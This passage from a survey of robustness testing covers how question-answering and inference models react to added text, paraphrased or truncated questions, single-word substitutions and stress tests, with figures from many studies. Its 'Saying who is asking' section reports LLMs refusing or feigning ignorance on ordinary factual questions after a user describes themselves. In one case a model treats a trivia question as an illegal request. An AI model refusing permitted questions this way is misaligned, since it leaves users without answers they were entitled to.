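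An average can stay still while individual answers change in both directions. To measure this, the researchers asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it. For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's rate of correct answers with the added text minus its rate without. The usual comparison of accuracies is the mean of Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel out. Their measure of instability is the mean size of the change,

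INS = (1/N) · Σ |Δᵢ|

less an estimate of what chance variation between repeated answers would produce. They also report the average loss among the 10% of questions that suffered most.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test above, GPT-5.4's average score fell by only 2.1 points, but its instability was 4.6 points and its score on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by 26.2. GPT-5.5 was steadier. Its average rose by 0.3 points, and its score on the worst-hit tenth fell by 10.0. Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on the worst-hit tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Web pages and unrelated earlier questions also caused instability, and more reasoning reduced it but did not eliminate it.

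Different models were unstable on different questions. The average correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00, and AddAny's word sequences had similarly transferred poorly between models. A model was most at risk on questions where it was already unsure, but its uncertainty barely predicted whether the nonsense would help or hurt. Finding out which answers an irrelevant text will change therefore requires testing the specific model on each question.

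## Questions reworded or cut to a few words

Researchers can also alter the question and leave the passage unchanged. Rewording the question without changing its meaning should not change the model's answer, while deleting the words that carry its meaning should lower the model's confidence. In 2018, two groups each tried one of these edits on SQuAD models from the same generation as those AddSent had misled, and the models did poorly on both.

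### Paraphrases by back-translation

Rewording questions requires a program that paraphrases reliably. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) built one from machine translation. It translates a question into Portuguese and French and then back into English, and gives a rewording a high probability if the Portuguese and French versions are likely to translate back to it. This favours natural English sentences that keep the question's meaning, since a translation system learns which sentences are plausible.

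The raw probability P(x′|x) of a rewording x′ is not comparable from one question x to another. A question with ten good paraphrases divides its probability among them, so each gets less than the only good paraphrase of another question. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the question comes back unchanged:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

A rewording counts as equivalent if S is at least 0.0008, a threshold derived from crowdworkers' judgements. In this black-box attack, the program tries such rewordings on the model until one changes the answer. In one case, BiDAF correctly answered "What has been the result of this publicity?" with "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When the question began with "What's been", it answered only "teacher misconduct".

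### From single flips to rules

Changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" might flip an answer from right to wrong. A developer has no time to read thousands of such cases, so Ribeiro and colleagues turned them into search-and-replace rules.

1. **Propose rules.** The program takes the smallest change, What → Which. It also proposes versions that include the next word (What color → Which color) or its part of speech (What NOUN → Which NOUN).
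2. **Filter them.** It applies each rule to many questions and keeps those that preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time, according to the score S. What → Which fails because it produces questions such as "Which is he doing?"
3. **Choose a short list.** It repeatedly adds the rule that contributes most to the flips already covered, with more weight for closer paraphrases. A rule that flips only questions already on the list adds little or nothing.
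4. **Ask a person.** Someone reads the list and rejects rules that change the meaning.

The table gives some of the rules it found for BiDAF, with the share of the model's correct answers that each one flipped.

| Rule | Altered question | Answer before and after | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ? → ?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km; more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| What VERB → So what VERB | So what is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching; educational institutions | 2% |
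| What VERB → And what VERB | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor; laboratory | 2% |
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal; wool | 1% |

These shares are small, and they overstate the effect on accuracy because they exclude any wrong answers that the same rule corrected. Still, adding a question mark flipped 202 answers, though it shouldn't change any.

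### What people accepted, and what retraining fixed

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to judge whether rewordings kept the original meaning in two other tasks, answering multiple-choice questions about pictures and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. At least ten workers rated each rewording, and it passed if the median rating was 4 or more out of 5. The program's top-scoring candidate both passed and changed the model's output in 36% of trials on picture questions and 26% on reviews. Workers who wrote their own rewordings did about equally well, at 34% and 25%. When workers instead chose from the program's top five candidates, the figures rose to 45% and 33%, so the program often produced a good paraphrase but did not rank it first.

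The human check was even more necessary for rules. Twenty-six people with graduate training in the field accepted on average only 8.7 of 20 rules for picture questions and 17.3 of 20 for reviews. The rules they accepted flipped 14.2% of correct outputs for picture questions and 10.9% for reviews, compared with about 3% for rules they devised themselves. The reading-comprehension rules in the table did not go through these studies, so the evidence that they preserve meaning is the score and that most of them look harmless.

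To repair both models, the researchers applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained them. Before retraining, the rules flipped 12.6% of correct outputs on each task. Afterwards, they flipped 1.4% on picture questions and 3.4% on reviews, while ordinary error rates changed by about a percentage point. Because the same rules were used for training and testing, the results don't show whether the retrained models would withstand other rewordings. Training on AddSent examples had looked similarly successful until Jia and Liang changed the attack.

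### SQuAD rewordings that people had checked

For SQuAD itself, the best measurement comes from Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*. They trained a network to rewrite a question around a suggested word or phrase and had two people rate each of 3,000 results. They kept a rewording only if both raters agreed that it preserved the meaning, and at most one per original question, which left a test set of 1,062 questions. No model was used to choose these questions, so they measure the effect of ordinary rewording rather than the worst rewording available.

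They also wrote 56 harder rewordings by hand, using words from the passage that appear near a wrong answer. One passage says that *Doctor Who* episodes "have been televised since 1963" and that filming for HDTV started in 2009. A model answered 2009 when asked in what year the series began being shown in HDTV, but 1963 when asked since what year it "has been televised in HDTV". The table gives F1 on both sets.

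| Model | Original questions | Checked rewordings | Original questions (hard set) | Hard rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 38.3 |

Ordinary rewording lowered scores by two or three points. BERT's score fell about as much as BiDAF's, although it had started 14 points higher, so pretraining had raised the score without making the model much less dependent on the wording.

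The hard rewordings exploit the same shortcut as AddSent, but they make the question resemble a sentence already in the passage instead of adding a sentence that resembles the question. A fair rewording can lower scores by 26 to 43 points, but these losses don't measure how often such rewordings occur, because Gan and Ng looked for passages with a tempting wrong answer. The set also has only 56 questions, so each one is worth almost two points.

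Retraining on 25,000 machine-made paraphrases recovered 0.8 to 2.4 points on the checked set. For the hard set, Gan and Ng generated training questions with phrases from the passage, which brought BERT to 73.9 and BiDAF to 47.5 but DrQA only to 49.9. The method in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) scored 1.0 point higher than BERT on the checked set and 4.2 points higher on the hard one.

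### Cutting the question word by word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, began with a different problem. A common way to explain a prediction is to highlight the words that matter most to it, and the importance of a word is how much the model's confidence drops without it:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here f(y | x) is the probability the model gives its original answer y, given the question x, and x₋ᵢ is the question without word i. If this measure is sound, deleting the unimportant words should leave the important ones. The procedure, called input reduction, works as follows.

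1. Record the model's answer to the full question.
2. Estimate the importance of each word. An exact calculation would run the model once per word, so the program estimates all the values at once from the gradient, which makes this a white-box method.
3. Delete the least important word.
4. If the answer is still the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, stop and keep the last version that gave the original answer.

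A wider search, which considers up to five candidates for deletion at each step, finds even shorter versions.

In one SQuAD passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. DrQA answered "Stanford University" at every step below. The two numbers are its confidence in where the answer starts and ends.

| What is left of the question | Confidence |
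|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

The first word removed was "Broncos", which identifies the team in the question. Confidence fell sharply only when "Where" was removed, so the model seems to have been selecting a place near some form of "practice".

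With the wider search, SQuAD questions shrank to 2.27 words on average and SNLI hypotheses to 1.50, with the premises left whole. The models' confidence was only slightly lower than on the full inputs, and sometimes it rose. For example, DrQA's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91 when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did".

People, unlike the model, did worse on the reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and showed the full versions to one group of workers and the reduced versions to another. On SQuAD, human F1 fell from 80.6 to 31.7. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% for entailments and from 76.2% to 60.6% for contradictions, but only from 55.4% to 52.7% for neutral pairs. Averaged over the three labels, people still got 47% of the reduced pairs right, compared with 33% for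 guessing. The remaining words apparently carry some information about the label, and classifiers that see only the hypothesis can use such information. A second SNLI model gave the same label as the first on 81.3% of the reduced pairs.

### Can an answer to "did" be wrong?

No answer to a reduced input such as "did" can be counted as wrong, because no reader could say what the correct answer is. DrQA, trained on the original SQuAD, also had no way to decline to answer. The search looks for fragments that keep the model's answer, so it doesn't show that the model is confident about fragments in general.

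The objection doesn't justify the model's high confidence, though. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is clumsy but still has some meaning. The passage names two places where a team practiced, so a reader who understood it would be unsure which to choose, but DrQA assigned a probability of 0.92 to the start of one of them. Reduced inputs are therefore best treated as evidence of how confident a model is and which words it uses.

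Feng and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards high probability for the right answer to a complete question and never rewards doubt. Training for too long was not the cause, because versions of DrQA saved earlier in training behaved much the same. Their repair adds a reward for doubt. They generated reduced versions x̃ of the training examples and trained the models further to maximise

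Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum is the usual objective on ordinary examples. H is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, and λ sets the weight of the second sum.

Accuracy on ordinary examples did not fall (77.4 before and 78.0 after on SQuAD), so the model had not needed its excess confidence to do the task. The reduced questions grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words and made more sense. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People scored 51.6 on the new reduced questions, up from 31.7 on the old ones but far below the 80.6 they scored on full questions. The gain on SNLI was smaller, with reduced inputs growing from 1.50 to 2.20 words. Further training on randomly shortened inputs did not help, so the choice of fragments mattered.

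### Opposite failures in the same model

The rewording rules reveal oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer although the question still means the same thing. Input reduction reveals overstability, where the model keeps its answer even after the question has lost its meaning. DrQA has both problems, since it lost points on Gan and Ng's checked rewordings and is also the model that ignored "Broncos".

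Both failures make sense if the model relies on matching words and familiar openings rather than on the meaning of the question. Such a model will change its answer when those cues change, even if the meaning stays the same, and will keep its answer when the cues survive but the meaning does not. Training on paraphrases teaches a model to keep its answer when the question is reworded, while the entropy term teaches it to be less certain when the question has lost its meaning, so success with one is no reason to expect success with the other.

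### Rewording questions for large language models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrased questions to 13 LLMs, including GPT-4.1, the strongest, in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They kept a paraphrase only if an LLM judge rated it equivalent to the original and an NLI model classified the two as entailing each other. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The LLMs answered without random sampling, so chance variation between runs should not explain differences between their answers.

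Rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than five points, but results on individual questions changed much more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 37.4% on average over all wordings. Yet its result (correct, wrong or no attempt) varied with the wording on 29.7% of the questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this happened on 15.1%. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither kind was fully consistent.

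Some of the instability on GSM8K may come from faulty paraphrases. Strong and weak models alike lost three to six points there, and a similar drop would appear if about one paraphrase in twenty had changed the problem. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges did not change their conclusions.

When the models paraphrased each question before answering it, six of the seven gave more correct answers on SimpleQA. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often.

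Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *The Wording Effect*. They tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on about 20 rewordings of each problem. On average, the share of problems a model got right in at least one version was 74.7 points higher than the share it got right in every version. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems and 38.2% when it had to get every version right.

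This is a worst-case score like AddSent's, but with about 20 attempts instead of at most five, so independent mistakes on 5% of attempts would lower it to 36%. No person checked the rewordings, and some look doubtful. The most harmful kind, which made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, turns a problem into a series of smaller questions. The abridged example that Thakur and colleagues print contains none of the measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it lacked information, which was correct if the full version omits them too. The least harmful edit is more informative, since it only added whitespace and still made 11.7% of correct answers wrong.

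Largely the same kinds of rewording did the most harm to all eight models. But Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, found individual edits that made one small model fail while others still answered correctly, which is enough to change a ranking.

Other results point to less sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared 12 prompt templates on seven LLMs and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference. The variation shrank considerably when an LLM judged the answers. Rigid scoring can't explain all of the sensitivity, though, because Thakur and colleagues also used an LLM judge. Sensitivity also depends on the task. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), four models chose which of several problems to deal with first, and 262 paraphrased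 prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in their choices.

### Saying who is asking

Accuracy can also fall when the question stays the same but the user adds a remark about themselves. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed a short self-description before factual questions. With a random, unrelated description, Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 87.6% to 60.0% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Newer models barely changed on this set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 92.8% to 92.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 93.3%. But on yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 53.2% to 44.1%. Its score fell more on SimpleQA, from 31.5% to 14.5% with a description of a gullible person and to 16.0% with a description of a sceptical one.

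All these figures come from runs with a system prompt instructing the model to answer objectively. Unrelated descriptions changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's SimpleQA accuracy by 22% of its normal value without that prompt and by 0.3% with it.

Many of the failures were refusals. Akpinar and colleagues sorted 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description of the user had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868, the model replied that it did not know something it answered under the other condition, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person. When a self-described safecracker asked which country calls its parliament the "Vouli", one model replied that it could not help with illegal activities.

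A persona assigned to the model itself is different, because it is an instruction that the model may be right to follow. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), one such persona lowered the correctness of Claude Opus's code from 0.92 to 0.67, partly because the model stayed in character and declined to write code. GPT-5.5's correctness fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

### Questions with a piece missing

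Unlike DrQA, LLMs can ask what the user means. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested whether five open models do, using factual questions with the person or thing they were about removed, much as input reduction removed "Broncos". The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. The guesses were less accurate than answers to the full questions, but their wording gave the user no sign of this.

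A model that gives the same output after a deletion is not always overstable. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a program removed an average of 65.3% of the characters from prompts containing worked examples without changing the content of the models' output. Models of around 70 billion parameters tolerated larger cuts than models of around 8 billion. A capable model can often do the task without worked examples, so keeping the same output may well be correct. A question that has lost its subject is different, because the answer depends on the missing word.

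## Inference models that judge by single words

Feng and colleagues found that people who saw the premise could label SNLI pairs better than chance even after a program had cut the hypothesis to a word or two. In 2018, two research groups removed the premise and trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so these classifiers should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is correct about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MNLI.

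### Hypotheses that reveal their label

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple text classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the matched and mismatched halves of MNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network that reads the words in order. It did only slightly better, with 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on both halves of MNLI, so most of the signal seems to be in the words themselves. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two for which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses.

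To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often a hypothesis containing the word w has the label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

The three labels are equally common, so an uninformative word would appear with each label about 33% of the time. However, all 52 hypotheses containing "nobody" were labelled contradiction, as were 88% of those containing "sleeping". Of the hypotheses containing "tall", 93% were labelled neutral, and of those containing "instrument", 90% were labelled entailment. Both research groups attributed such patterns to the crowdworkers' habits.

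| Label | Typical words in SNLI | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | Replacing "dog", "guitar", "beach" or an exact number with something vaguer |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, because | Adding a plausible detail or reason that the caption leaves out |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Denying the scene, putting the people in it to sleep, or turning a dog into a cat |

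The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For the caption about two dogs in a field, their sample answers included "animals outdoors" for entailment and a purpose, "to catch a stick", for neutral. Length is also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, probably because deleting words from the caption is a quick way to write an entailment. None of these clues is very common, so the classifier's score depends on many of them.

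Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full models depend on the clues by dividing the test sets into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had not. ESIM, trained and tested with premises, scored 92.6% on the easy part of SNLI and 71.3% on the hard part. On the matched half of MNLI, it scored 86.2% on the easy items and 59.3% on the hard ones.

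The gap measures the shortcut only indirectly, because a model could use the premise on easy items too, and hard items may be harder for other reasons. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) addresses this by pairing SNLI hypotheses with uninformative premises. RoBERTa was still 23.3 points more accurate on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it did worse than chance. A model that only lacked information would have been near chance on both. RoBERTa was following the same clues as the simple classifier, and on hard items those clues point to the wrong label.

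Deleting the easy items from a dataset does not solve the problem. If all contradictions containing "no" are deleted, the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels instead. The deletion also removes examples that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. The problem comes from how words are distributed across the labels, even though each item is correct on its own.

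Hypotheses written by LLMs reveal their labels even more than those written by crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses using the SNLI instructions and about a third of its training captions. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the three new datasets. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's (88%) than on other human ones (72%), so GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain many of the same patterns in a stronger form.

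### One word replaced

Hypothesis-only classifiers show whether a model can ignore the premise on a given dataset. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether models could compare two words when the premise and hypothesis were otherwise identical.

1. **Replace a word.** A program takes a premise from the SNLI training set and changes one word or short phrase to make the hypothesis. A synonym or a more general word should give an entailment. An antonym, or another member of the same class, should give a contradiction: "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar". As in SNLI, both sentences describe the same scene.
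2. **Filter.** The program discards a sentence if the new word forms a pair with its neighbour that is rare in Wikipedia, which catches cases such as "Michael Syria" for "Michael Jordan".
3. **Check.** Three crowdworkers say whether the sentences describe the same event, whether the second adds information, and whether it is incorrect. One complaint of the last kind removes the item, and the majority decides the label.

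This produced 8,193 items. All the replacement words occur in the SNLI training set, so no model could fail because a word was new to it. People find the new items easier than SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

The researchers tested three neural models that learn only from text and two systems that use WordNet. One of these two, KIM, is a version of ESIM that receives the WordNet relation between each pair of aligned words. The other is an untrained set of rules that looks up the original word and its replacement and outputs "contradiction", for example, if they are antonyms or share a close parent category. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both test sets and for some of the 14 categories of replacement. The categories not shown include nationalities, drinks, rooms and materials.

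| Items | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual encoder | KIM | WordNet rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set | 84.7 | 87.9 | 86.0 | 88.6 | – |
| New set | 51.9 | 65.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| Colours (red, blue) | 85.0 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Antonyms (loves, dislikes) | 41.6 | 70.4 | 58.2 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| Numbers (five, seven) | 53.5 | 75.5 | 53.1 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 15.2 | 25.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
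| Ordinals (fifth, 16th) | 2.1 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 31.7 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 97.5 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 92.1 | 70.5 |

Total scores on the new set can mislead because 7,164 of its items are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system in the table. Scores by category are more informative. The three text-only models did well on synonyms, where the answer is entailment, and often badly on contradictions. We would expect this pattern if they call two sentences an entailment whenever nearly all the words match, which is a form of overstability.

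KIM held up best among the neural models because it received the one piece of knowledge that the test requires. It differs from ESIM only in the WordNet relations, which added 0.7 points on SNLI and 17.9 on the new set. Knowledge of how words are related evidently helps little on SNLI, so its leaderboard could not have revealed that the other models lacked it. But having the relation is not always enough. On the planet items, a small sample of 60, the WordNet rules got every one right and KIM got 5.0%, perhaps because planets are so rare in SNLI that KIM had little chance to learn what their relation implies.

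The models without WordNet had to learn from word vectors and training examples, and neither was reliable. Decomposable Attention, which keeps its word vectors fixed, scored 46.2% on contradictory pairs with moderately similar vectors and 20.2% on those with the most similar ones. Wang and Bansal had suspected the same problem in question answering. ESIM, which adjusts its vectors during training, could learn which words contradict each other, but largely one pair at a time. It scored 40.2% on pairs it had never seen in a contradiction, 70.6% on pairs it had seen in one to four, and 98.5% on pairs it had seen in a hundred or more. Adding MNLI to the training data raised the three models' overall accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

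Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, reversed the test by replacing a word that the premise and hypothesis share, such as "girl", with the same new word in both. This leaves the correct label unchanged, so any change in the model's answer is oversensitivity. Models fine-tuned on inference data and two small LLMs were about as accurate on the new versions as on the originals. Each original had at least 20 new versions, and the researchers then counted it as solved only if the model answered a minimum share of them correctly. For most models, this score fell below ordinary accuracy once the minimum exceeded roughly half.

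Zgreabăn and colleagues call this poor generalisation, which seems too strong. Raising the minimum can only lower the score, and the point where the score falls below ordinary accuracy does not show how far it drops afterwards. They also report that when models had classified the original correctly, the models got 97% of its versions right.

### Stress tests

A model can fail on an inference for many reasons besides not knowing how two words are related. For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues read 100 of a leading model's errors on each half of MNLI. On the matched half, the most common identifiable causes were misleading word overlap (29%) and negation words (13%). They then wrote programs that generate large numbers of test items for six of the causes.

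Two of the tests require a specific skill, understanding antonyms in one and reasoning about numbers in the other. For the antonym test, the program replaces a noun or adjective in an MNLI sentence with its antonym and pairs the result with the original, so every pair should be a contradiction. The numerical test uses simple sentences from algebra problems. For example, "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags" entails that Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement. Reversing an entailed pair gives a neutral one, because Tim could have less than 750 pounds without having 350.

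Three other tests add a distraction that should not matter, because joining a statement that is always true (a tautology) to a sentence leaves its truth unchanged. If a premise entails "The country's history has been turbulent", it also entails "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". The sixth test misspells one word of the hypothesis, by swapping two letters or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key.

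The table gives the average accuracy of six models and the range from worst to best. Where a test has two halves, the figures are for the matched half of MNLI.

| Test | What it isolates | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered MNLI | – | 70.5% | 63.5–74.2% |
| Antonyms | Recognising opposites | 16.2% | 6.3–36.4% |
| Numerical reasoning | Comparing quantities | 28.7% | 21.2–31.3% |
| "And true is true" after the hypothesis | Dependence on word overlap | 53.3% | 47.2–58.3% |
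| "And false is not true" after the hypothesis | Reaction to a negation word | 47.2% | 39.5–52.4% |
| "And true is true" five times after the premise | Reaction to a long premise | 52.8% | 48.0–63.7% |
| Spelling errors | Tolerance of noise | 61.6% | 51.1–68.3% |

On the antonym and numerical tests, most models did worse than the 33% expected from guessing. They were consistently wrong because the two sentences share almost all their words. About 86% of the antonym errors were false answers of "entailment", as were 78% of the numerical errors shared by the best and worst models. Most of the remaining numerical errors were entailments with "more than" or "less than" that the models labelled contradictions. MNLI's crowdworkers had often used these phrases to write contradictions, so this is another annotation artefact.

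The tautologies produced the opposite error. The extra words reduced the overlap between the sentences, and the models switched to "neutral". For one ensemble, false "neutral" answers rose from 33% of all errors on ordinary items to 85% when "and true is true" followed the hypothesis. Naik and colleagues found that adding "and false is not true" also increased false "neutral" answers but not false contradictions, even though "no" and "nobody" signal contradiction in the training data. In these models, the reduced overlap did more harm than the misleading clue from "not".

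Spelling errors most lowered the scores of models that depend on whole-word vectors. The model that scored highest without these errors fell from 74.2% to 51.1%, while an ensemble that also builds word vectors from letters fell only from 73.7% to 68.3%.

An odd tautology at the end of a sentence might also confuse people. When three annotators checked the items, their labels matched the intended ones for 91% of the word-overlap items and 85% of those with long premises, rates that Naik and colleagues consider similar to those for ordinary MNLI. The antonym labels are less reliable, since at least two annotators confirmed the contradiction in only 86% of the sampled pairs. Still, label errors could explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy to 16%.

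Adversarial training failed here much as it had with AddSent. A simple baseline network trained on items with "and false is not true" learned to disregard only that phrase. Its score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but it scored 49.0% when the tautology was "green is not red" instead.

### The same tests on later models

Pretraining removed some of these weaknesses. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that a later model scored 90.6% on ordinary MNLI, 89.1% on antonyms and about 90% with spelling errors. Tautologies still lowered its score, to 83.1% with "and true is true" and 76.8% with the negated version.

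GPT-4 did worse with tautologies than this model. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, added phrases such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. It scored 67.3% when given worked examples and told to reason step by step. The labels are open to doubt, however, because the added phrases included "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change", which are not tautologies. A careful reader could fairly answer that the premise does not establish them. An LLM given a short instruction also has to guess how MNLI's annotators apply the labels, which a model trained on MNLI learns from the data.

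### Shortcuts or memory

If an LLM gives the right label to a damaged test item, it may be using a shortcut that still works despite the damage, or it may have memorized the original item during pretraining.

*Lost in Inference* offers some evidence that models' scores do not depend on recalling test items from training. Its researchers trained two models from scratch, so they could search the training text for runs of eight tokens that also occur in test items. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI contained such runs, probably because the premises come from public sources. Leaving those items out hardly changed the scores. This evidence comes only from the 70-billion-parameter model, because the 8-billion-parameter one had not yet risen above chance on either dataset.

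*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tries to separate the two explanations by removing whole classes of words from the premise and the hypothesis. Without nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors" become "Two are running through a" and "There are outdoors". In earlier work on fine-tuned models, people found many such items difficult or impossible to label, while the models kept much of their accuracy. The new study compares the results of eight LLMs on MNLI and ANLI, a dataset with fewer easy clues because its writers were trying to fool strong models.

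Because the systems start from different scores, the researchers measure the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the intact items, s_pert is accuracy on the altered ones, and c is chance, which is one third for three labels. A model that dropped to guessing would have an R of 0. The accuracy of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI for comparison, falls from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns, so its R is (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72%.

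Damaged input pushes LLMs towards a single answer, so a correction was necessary. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96% of MNLI items. Where a model's answer scores were available, the researchers subtracted each label's average score over all items before choosing the label with the highest score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI by raw accuracy and 49% after this correction.

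| System | MNLI, intact | R without nouns | ANLI, intact | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
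| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72% on MNLI and 14 to 29% on ANLI. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest MNLI figure, but it provides no answer scores, so part of its loss may come from an uncorrected preference for one label. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Reasoning may reduce dependence on surface clues, but this result comes from one model, 400 items per task and uncorrected scores.

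Clues in the hypothesis explain only part of the contrast between the datasets. With the premise removed, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer kept a larger share of their above-chance performance on ANLI (32 to 37%) than on MNLI (17 to 29%). ANLI also seems to depend more on specific details. Removing numbers barely reduced the four open models' above-chance performance on MNLI but reduced it by about 30% on ANLI.

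### Looking for traces of the test items

If memorization explained the results, damaging the items should reduce a model's accuracy less on those it had seen than on the rest. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked in three ways for signs that models had seen the items.

- **Guessing a hidden word.** Qwen3.8-27B had to restore a masked word. It managed 43 to 70% on tasks with two sentences, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the word occurred nowhere else in the item, it managed 23 to 35%, with ANLI about level with MNLI.
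- **Probability of rare tokens.** A model that has seen a text tends to find even its unusual words likely. OLMo 3 32B gave the highest such scores to the first two rounds of ANLI, which use Wikipedia passages. Qwen did not show this pattern.
- **Exact matches.** The researchers searched the public training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for runs of 13 tokens. They found about 72% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI and 21% of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses turned up in only 1 to 4% of cases.

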